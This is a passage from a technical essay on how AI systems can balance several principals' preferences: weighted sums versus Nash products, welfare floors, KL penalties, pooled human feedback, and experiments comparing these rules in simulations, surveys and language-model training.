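The average alternates around the even split and gets closer to it. After 99 rounds, A's expected utility is 0.499. If the algorithm also searches for the best share for each new policy, it reaches (0.5, 0.5) in the first round by giving the policy that favors B a share of 4/9.

The algorithm can stop when the best policy's score exceeds the current mixture's by less than a set tolerance. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses this rule when applying Frank–Wolfe to warehouse work. In the example, the best policy scores 10 in the first round and the mixture scores 2. At the even split, both score 2, so the algorithm can stop. However, the theory behind the fastest versions doesn't cover a logarithm near zero. *Reward is enough for convex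 MDPs* (2021) assumes that the objective's slope changes at a limited rate, but a logarithm's slope grows without limit as a principal's gain approaches zero. Builders should therefore start from a policy that gives every principal some gain.

Every policy found in this run gives one principal everything, although the AI could have split the resource. An AI that draws one policy from the mixture and follows it therefore picks at random which principal gets everything. If the builders deploy only the last policy found, the choice isn't even a fair random draw. The guarantees in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also apply to a mixture of policies.

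The algorithm does better when the compromise is a vertex. In the three-option example with b = 0.6, suppose it starts from a lottery worth (0.9, 0.1). It first adds B's favorite, which brings the average to (0.45, 0.55). With the new weights, the middle option scores 2.42, A's favorite 2.22 and B's favorite 1.82. The algorithm adds the middle option in this round and every later one. After 100 rounds, the middle option makes up 98% of the mixture.

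An agent also falls short of the best possible Nash product while it is learning how its environment works. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) adds up this shortfall over the course of learning. With n principals and episodes of H steps, the sum grows at least in proportion to n(H/2)^n. The Nash product itself can be as large as H^n if each principal's total utility can be as large as H. Measured as a fraction of H^n, the paper's upper bound on the summed shortfall grows only in proportion to n, apart from logarithmic factors.

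### Policies that randomize or remember

When an agent maximizes the expected sum of a single reward over an unlimited time, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain that when the agent combines the totals of several rewards in a nonlinear way, the best policy may have to randomize or depend on the past.

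The assistant's Nash point lies halfway between its two deterministic policies. Choosing between them with a coin flip at the start would reach that point in expectation, but one principal would never get any work done. The builders can instead convert the mixture into one policy that randomizes between the two jobs whenever the assistant is idle. An assistant that serves only A spends 50% of its time idle and about to start A's job, and one that serves only B spends 10% of its time idle and about to start B's. Averaging the two policies gives 25% for A and 5% for B, so the idle assistant should choose A's job with probability 25/30, or 5/6.

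Giving each job a chance of 1/2 would be a mistake, because B's job takes so long that the assistant would spend 75% of its time on B and about 8% on A. Mandal and Gan note more generally that averaging frequencies is different from averaging policies, because the choice of action also affects how often the agent returns to each state.

With probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, the assistant chooses a new job every 3 hours and 20 minutes on average, so over a month both principals get close to their expected share. If it made only one choice, one principal would still get nothing, even after the conversion.

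Luo and Pappas show that, with K principals, a rule that always rewards a gain to any principal has an optimal policy that mixes at most K deterministic policies, and the agent may have to randomize in up to K states. With two principals, randomizing in one state is enough, because each edge of the frontier joins policies that differ in a single state.

An assistant with a memory doesn't need to choose at random. It can do five jobs for A, then one for B, and repeat. Each cycle takes 20 hours, of which 5 go to A and 9 to B, so the utilities are again 0.25 and 0.45. B never waits longer than one cycle.

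Memory matters more when the compromise is a rule about outcomes. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can repeatedly give one unit to either of two parties and wants the smaller total to be as large as possible, so its best choice depends on what each party already has. They also prove that no step-by-step reward adds up to the logarithm of another reward's total in every possible history, provided the agent discounts each further step by no more than half. Such a reward may exist for a single known environment, but it would no longer work if the environment changed.

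The builders can include each principal's running total in the state and give the reward at the end. This solves the problem for small groups, but Roijers and colleagues warn that the number of states can grow very rapidly. If an AI gives out 30 free hours, there are 31 possible final divisions between two principals and more than 200 million among ten.

### A minimum for each principal

Builders can also keep the weighted sum and add a *welfare floor*, a minimum utility for each principal. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyze such floors for models that choose between two answers. The model maximizes the weighted sum subject to uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n, where bₙ is that person's floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution also maximizes a sum without floors,

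Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)·uₙ,

where the extra weight ηₙ is never negative, and is zero unless person n ends up exactly at the floor.

In the divisible example with w = 0.6 and a floor of 0.3 for each principal, the AI gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. B's floor binds and adds 0.2 to B's weight of 0.4. The original weighted sum falls by this extra weight times any small increase in B's floor, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.002.

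Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the solution as an ordinary weighted sum with more weight on the people who need protection. Here, an extra 0.2 raises B's weight to 0.6, the same as A's, so every split gives the same weighted sum. If the builders use the new weights and remove the floor, the AI may give B nothing.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simple learning task with minimum rewards, where no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. The usual training method raises a principal's extra weight while that principal is below its floor and lowers it while they are above. Suppose each adjustment is a tenth of the gap. In the divisible example, when A gets everything, B is 0.3 below its floor and its weight rises by 0.03. When B gets everything, it is 0.7 above its floor and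 its weight falls by 0.07. The extra weight hovers around 0.2, and B gets everything in three rounds out of ten. B's average share is therefore 0.3, as required, but whenever training stops, the current policy is a corner solution.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the extra weights after training and to include them in the state the agent observes. Each extra weight then records how much a principal is owed. This ensures that each principal gets its minimum over a long series of decisions, but it can't split a single decision between principals.

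Floors shrink the jump that a weighted sum produces at w = 1/2, but they don't remove it. With floors of 0.3, the shares are (0.7, 0.3) for any w above 1/2 and (0.3, 0.7) for any w below it. One of the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose is what each person would expect from random dictatorship. With w = 0.6, those floors are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. That leaves nothing else to divide, so A and B get the same shares as under the weighted Nash product.

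A floor on expected utility also lets the AI gamble. In the three-option example with b = 0.6, w = 0.7 and a floor of 0.3, the AI chooses the middle option half the time and A's favorite the other half. B's expected utility is exactly 0.3, but B gets nothing whenever the AI chooses A's favorite. A floor on every outcome, like the one suggested earlier for lotteries, would prevent this.

### The penalty for departing from a reference model

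A language model has already learned to write before reinforcement learning begins. Builders usually want to preserve most of what it learned, so they subtract a penalty for departing from this earlier model, called the *reference model*. The new model maximizes

expected reward − β × (divergence from the reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

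(reference probability) × exp(reward/β).

Suppose there are only two answers, A's favorite and B's favorite, and the reference model gives each half the time. With weight w on A, A's favorite gets reward w and B's gets 1−w. The new model gives A's favorite with probability σ((2w−1)/β), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). For w = 0.6, this is σ(0.2/β).

| Weight on A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
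| 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.88 | nearly 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.98 | nearly 1 |

The penalty replaces the sudden jump at w = 1/2 with a gradual change, but each answer still favors one side completely. The penalty also favors answers the reference model already gives often, whether or not they are fair. For example, suppose there is also a middle answer worth 0.5 to each principal, and the reference model gives it 90% of the time and each principal's favorite 5% of the time. With w = 0.6, the new model gives the middle answer 85% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 11% of the time at β = 0.02. How often the model compromises therefore depends on how common the compromise was before training and on how strong the penalty is.

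*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a weak penalty can leave a model with very few distinct answers. As the penalty's weight β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in how far two policies are from the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which leads the model to give answers in proportion to their rewards. In the example with two answers, A's favorite would appear 60% of the time and B's 40%. This prevents the collapse but doesn't produce a compromise, because it is random dictatorship, with each principal's weight as the probability of getting their favorite.

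### Why feedback needs party labels

All these methods require the builders to know each principal's reward. For language models, the builders usually have to learn it from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model, assuming that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two answers' rewards.

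*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large parties and three alternatives. The first party values the alternatives at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. When the first alternative is compared with the middle one, 62% of the first party and 38% of the second choose the first alternative, so the pooled result is 50%. The other two comparisons also pool to 50%, so the fitted model gives all three alternatives the same reward. Random variation in the data could then lead the AI to choose the first or third alternative, which would leave one party with nothing.

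If the builders label each comparison with the party that made it, they can fit two reward models and see that only the middle alternative gives both parties something. The Nash product is 1/4 for the middle and 0 for either extreme. If the AI can randomize, the builders need a rule that scores each outcome to rank the middle above a coin flip between the extremes. Zhong and colleagues estimate the parties' rewards together, so that what the parties have in common improves every estimate. They then choose a policy that does well under cautious estimates. Their guarantees assume that people answer honestly.

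Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training a model on pooled feedback instead gives each person the same expected welfare as if the model picked a random labeler for every question and gave that labeler's choice. This result assumes that people's utilities are linear in known features and that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. If people also answer without error and each contributes the same share of the labels on every question, this is random dictatorship. A group's chance of deciding depends on how many of the labels its members provide.

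Pooling also loses information about how much people care. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the standard method gives less influence to people with strong, consistent preferences. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1 and 30% value it at −10, while everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average utility is −2.3, but about 51% of the comparisons favor it, so the model learns to prefer it. The paper's alternative fitting method recovers the ranking by average utility without labels for who made each comparison, if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

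But even a perfect estimate of the average is enough only for maximizing a weighted sum. In Zhong and colleagues' example, the average is 1/2 for every alternative, so it can't be used to identify the one that is a compromise. The Nash product, max-min and welfare floors all require each party's utility separately.

Labels may not be enough either. Someone who always prefers their favorite to the middle option, and the middle option to the other side's favorite, gives the same three answers whether the middle option is worth 0.9 or 0.1 to them. The standard model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose inconsistently, so consistent answers provide little information about the middle option's value. The builders could instead measure that value with lotteries, as in the example of the three holiday destinations.

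## What happened when the rules were run

Researchers have compared the weighted sum with other rules in a simulation, on recorded human choices, in a survey and in the training of language models. Maximizing the sum often gave some parties bad results. Most of these experiments don't isolate the cause, which could be a flat frontier, utilities in mismatched units, or an option that favors one side and has a higher total.

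### Five warehouses and one monitor

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) simulates an agent that watches five warehouses for several parties. A warehouse can be normal, at risk or in an incident. At each step the agent can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal. Each of the others moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Every party has a list of warehouses it cares about and loses utility when one of them is in an incident and the agent isn't inspecting it.

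The size of the loss depends on the warehouse and on a scale that the researchers drew at random for each party. With five parties, the scale ranged from 0.25 to 5, so one party's losses could count 20 times as much as another's for the same incident.

Alamdari and colleagues ran six rules:

- The unweighted sum adds up the parties' raw utilities.
- Max-min raises the lowest raw utility as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.
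- The *max-quantile* rule scores a policy for each party by the fraction of all policies that the party likes no better, then makes the lowest score as high as possible. (Echenique and Núñez's compromise rule uses the same idea.)
- The Borda rule adds up those fractions.
- Two approval rules count the parties for whom the policy beats 80% or 90% of all policies.

To compare the results, they rescaled each party's utility so that its worst policy gave 0 and its best gave 1. The table shows averages over ten random versions of the task. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when everyone does equally well to 0.8 when one of five parties gets everything. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rescaled utilities.

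| Rule | Gini, five parties | Nash welfare, five parties | Gini, ten parties | Nash welfare, ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Max-min | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

In the version with five parties, each party cared about a different warehouse, and the agent that maximized the sum almost ignored one party. The other four must have fared unequally too, since giving one party nothing and treating the rest alike would have produced a Gini index of only 0.2.

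In the ten-party version, each party cared about a random subset of the warehouses. These subsets overlapped, so ignoring a party was harder. The sum's Gini index fell to 0.20, still about three times that of the max-quantile rule.

Max-min did badly because it also compared raw utilities. All the utilities here are losses, so a party whose utility has a large scale tends to look worst off, and the agent spends its inspections on that party's warehouses.

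The Borda rule is also a plain sum, yet with five parties its outcomes were almost as equal as those of the max-quantile rule, so summing alone isn't enough to produce a lopsided result. But unlike the ordinary sum, Borda puts all parties on a common scale and builds in diminishing returns. Alamdari and colleagues show that beyond a certain point, equal gains in utility move a party past fewer and fewer policies. The experiment can't separate these two effects. A sum of the rescaled utilities would have helped, but it wasn't among the six rules.

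The Nash product was not run as a rule either, and was used only to compare the results of other rules. Maximizing the product of the rescaled utilities would by definition have given the highest Nash welfare in each version of the task, but the resulting Gini index could have been higher or lower than the max-quantile rule's.

The max-quantile rule also comes with a guarantee that, however much the parties disagree, some policy is at least as good for each of them as about 37% (1/e) of all policies. This guarantee is weak, and in practice the rule usually has to do much better to be useful.

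### Preferences fitted to real choices

The warehouse simulation used random scales, but real people's preferences have to be estimated. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated them from four sets of recorded choices, in which people chose between patients who needed a kidney, recipients of donated food, groups of characters in trolley problems, or answers from language models. The food data came from only 19 people, while the language-model data came from 2,387 annotators. For each person, the researchers fitted a utility that adds up features of an option, such as a patient's years on the waiting list. They then calculated everyone's welfare under different ways of combining these utilities. A welfare of 0 means that a person does as well as if the model picked between the two options at random.

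For each question, a model that maximizes the weighted sum picks the answer with the higher weighted total, so unless there are ties, its policy is a vertex of the feasible set.

That vertex can be a compromise that matches nobody's ideal, because maximizing the sum decides each question in favor of the people who care more about it. Many such trades are possible when there are many questions and people's interests vary.

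Random dictatorship doesn't make these trades because it doesn't take into account how much people care. The table shows how much of the maximum total welfare was lost when everyone had an equal chance of deciding.

| Choices about | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

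The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. In theory it could be almost total if a few people cared intensely about something and most others leaned slightly the other way, but none of the four datasets looked like that.

Ordinary training on pooled feedback produces a similar lottery, in which the model in effect copies a randomly chosen labeler on each question. This happens because training adjusts the model until its answers favor each feature as much, on average, as the pooled labels do. If people's utilities depend only on those features, nothing else about the model affects their expected welfare.

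Suppose answers differ only in length and 70% of the labels favor the shorter one. The trained model gives the shorter answer 70% of the time. If the builders then make the model always give its most likely answer, it returns to a corner solution, and people who prefer long answers never get one.

Wojtowicz and colleagues examined who would be harmed in the language-model data, assuming that people choose almost without error. The sum, pooled training and random dictatorship would each have left some annotators worse off than answers picked at random. Welfare varied least from person to person under random dictatorship, both in this dataset and in the other three.

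Welfare floors kept every annotator at or above the chosen level, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor approached 0. Most of this drop came from a few annotators whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else. These effects of one person on another are hard to measure, though. Separate estimates from two halves of each annotator's choices had a correlation of only 0.39.

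A floor of 0 is also a low standard. It ensures that nobody does worse than they would with random answers, but a person held exactly at the floor gains nothing from the model, even if they could have gained a lot.

The accuracy of the harm estimates depends on the accuracy of the fitted utilities. On choices left out of the fitting, these utilities predicted 88% of decisions about kidneys, 80% about food, 75% about language-model answers and 60% about trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%. The units are also a problem, because the fitting method gives larger utilities to people who choose more consistently. Those people then have more influence on the sum even if they don't care more.

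### What people consider a compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule matches people's own idea of a compromise. Participants read about three groups of equal size and three proposals that would, for example, lower the cost of a medical visit, then chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal saved two groups $101 each per visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), and the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

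The study had four versions, with 102 participants in each. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which area represents the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which volume represents the product, or both. In the scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants in each version gave 216 answers.

| What participants saw | Chose the Nash proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
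|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |

Participants preferred the Nash proposal by the widest margin when they saw the area chart or both charts, although the area chart should have favored the sum. Where the rules chose different proposals, participants also preferred the Nash proposal to the max-min proposal and to the one chosen by a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty.

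The answers from people who saw only numbers are less reliable. When the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, only 42% of them picked it, compared with 73% of those who saw the area chart. Guessing would have produced 33%. All the participants lived in the United States and had first passed a chart-reading test that about four in five people failed.

The study is better evidence that people want a concave rule for money, time and years of life than that they want one for utilities. A participant may think that the first $50 off a medical bill helps more than the next $50. If each group's utility is the square root of its savings, the equal proposal has a sum of 21.4 and the lopsided one 21.1, so maximizing the sum of utilities also selects the equal proposal. The results therefore don't show that people reject adding up utilities.

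Moore and colleagues gave language models the same scenarios as text. GPT-4 favored the Nash proposal even more strongly than the human participants did. But in the scenarios with only three possible amounts, like the one above, it generally did no better than chance at picking the proposal that both rules favored. It did better when the prompt explained how to compute the Nash product and in scenarios with more varied amounts. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current systems would choose. Later studies have mostly trained newer models on different rules instead of asking for their judgment.

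The choice between the two rules may matter less often than the survey suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing datasets, the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 moral dilemmas (about 1.5%), 89 of 12,600 trolley problems (about 0.7%) and 3 of 291 cases from a dataset on annotators' differing judgments (about 1%). These figures depend heavily on how one turns each dataset into utilities, and an AI that makes millions of decisions would still face many cases where the rules disagree.

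### Training language models with different rules

An earlier experiment also found little difference between the rules. As Moore and colleagues recount, Michiel Bakker and colleagues used a language model in 2022 to write statements that people with different views could agree on. They ranked the statements by predicted agreement, combining individual predictions with a sum, a Nash product or a max-min rule. All three rules did about equally well, and better than a model that ignored individual preferences. One would expect this if some statements appeal to nearly everyone.

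Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, found a larger difference. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to balance its user's welfare against a measure they call the model's own welfare. Half of the user's welfare depends on the quality of the answer, and the rest on how short it is and how little time the model spends reasoning. The model's welfare also includes quality and length, but 20% of it depends on whether its reasoning follows a prescribed format and another 20% on the quality of a payoff table it must write. They trained one version on the average of the two welfare scores and another on their geometric mean, which ranks individual answers in the same order as the Nash product.

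| Task | User's welfare, average | User's welfare, geometric mean | Model's welfare, average | Model's welfare, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 |

On mathematics and writing, the geometric mean raised the user's welfare and slightly lowered the model's. That looks like what a concave rule should do for the side that is worse off. On the other two tasks, both sides gained. On all four tasks, the model trained on the geometric mean also had a higher average of the two scores than the model trained to maximize that average. On mathematics, the averages were 0.514 and 0.459.

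A policy that perfectly maximized the average could not have scored a lower average than the policy trained on the geometric mean. Training had therefore stopped short of the best policy, and some or all of the geometric mean's advantage came from its being easier to learn from. A third version gives further evidence of this, because it learned from the user's welfare alone yet reached only 0.378 on mathematics, less than the 0.417 achieved with the geometric mean. The geometric mean may be a good training signal for this task, but the experiment doesn't show that maximizing a sum leads to a corner solution.

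Zhu and colleagues report that their method raised social welfare by an average of 7.2%, but they measure social welfare with the same geometric mean they trained on. Human raters preferred the new model to earlier versions, but the rating study didn't include the version trained on the average.

Training dynamics also complicate Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine ways to combine accuracy, brevity and clarity. The nine include a fixed weighted sum, a rule that targets the largest shortfall, and one that applies Nash's bargaining rule to each training update. Under the last two rules, accuracy fell at least 0.10 from its peak on two Qwen2.5 models. Both rules avoided this problem on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy under the fixed sum fell 0.20 as answers got shorter. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. When Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models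 for accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 under a fixed sum of all three objectives, so most of the problem came from combining the objectives.

The outcome also depends on how much the objectives conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained a separate model at each of several fixed weights. In one dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favored different answers in only 3% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity favored different answers in 77% of pairs. In their main set of runs, no weight improved both; models became briefer when the weight on helpfulness was low and more helpful when it was high.

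In a second dataset, rated by GPT-4, the objectives conflicted in fewer than 20% of pairs, yet no weight improved both. Much of this apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers that lowered the scores. Both scores rose when Tsoi and Dönmez prevented the models from repeating themselves, so an evaluator that penalizes repetition can make compatible objectives appear to conflict.

In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey of this field, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that methods for combining conflicting preferences depend strongly on the choice of welfare function. The direct comparisons only partly support this. The rules gave similar results when many people liked the same statements, and a rule's effect on learning during training can hide its effect on fairness.

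### Mismatched units or a flat frontier

Maximizing the sum produced its most lopsided result in the warehouse experiment, even though a good compromise was available. The max-quantile rule gave each of the five parties about 0.54. On a flat frontier between the parties' favorite outcomes, where giving one party its best result leaves the others with nothing, equal treatment would give each party only 0.2. The frontier therefore bends far outward, so flatness can't explain the lopsided result.

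Mismatched units can leave one party with almost nothing even when the frontier is strongly curved. Suppose A and B share a divisible resource, and each one's utility is the square root of its share. With equal weights and matching units, an even split gives the highest sum. If we multiply A's utility by 20, the largest possible mismatch between the scales of the five warehouse parties, the sum is highest when A gets 400 times as much as B, which leaves B about a quarter of one percent of the resource. This supports Alamdari and colleagues' explanation that the sum did badly because of the random scales.

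In the survey by Moore and colleagues, by contrast, all groups' results are in the same units. The sum favors the lopsided proposal because it saves more money in total, so better units would not change the outcome. Anyone who prefers the equal proposal has to value the savings differently or use a concave rule.

None of these experiments tests the sudden jump that a flat frontier produces at equal weights. Tsoi and Dönmez varied the weights, but their training method keeps each model close to a reference model, which smooths out such jumps. The jump follows from the mathematics and doesn't need an experiment to confirm it, but it remains unknown how often the frontiers in real tasks are flat enough for the jump to matter.

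To find out why their own system favors one principal, builders can put the utilities on a common scale, maximize the sum again, and then change the weights slightly. If a compromise appears and remains after the weights change, the units were the main problem. If the result still swings from one principal to the other, the frontier is too flat for any fixed weights to produce a stable compromise.
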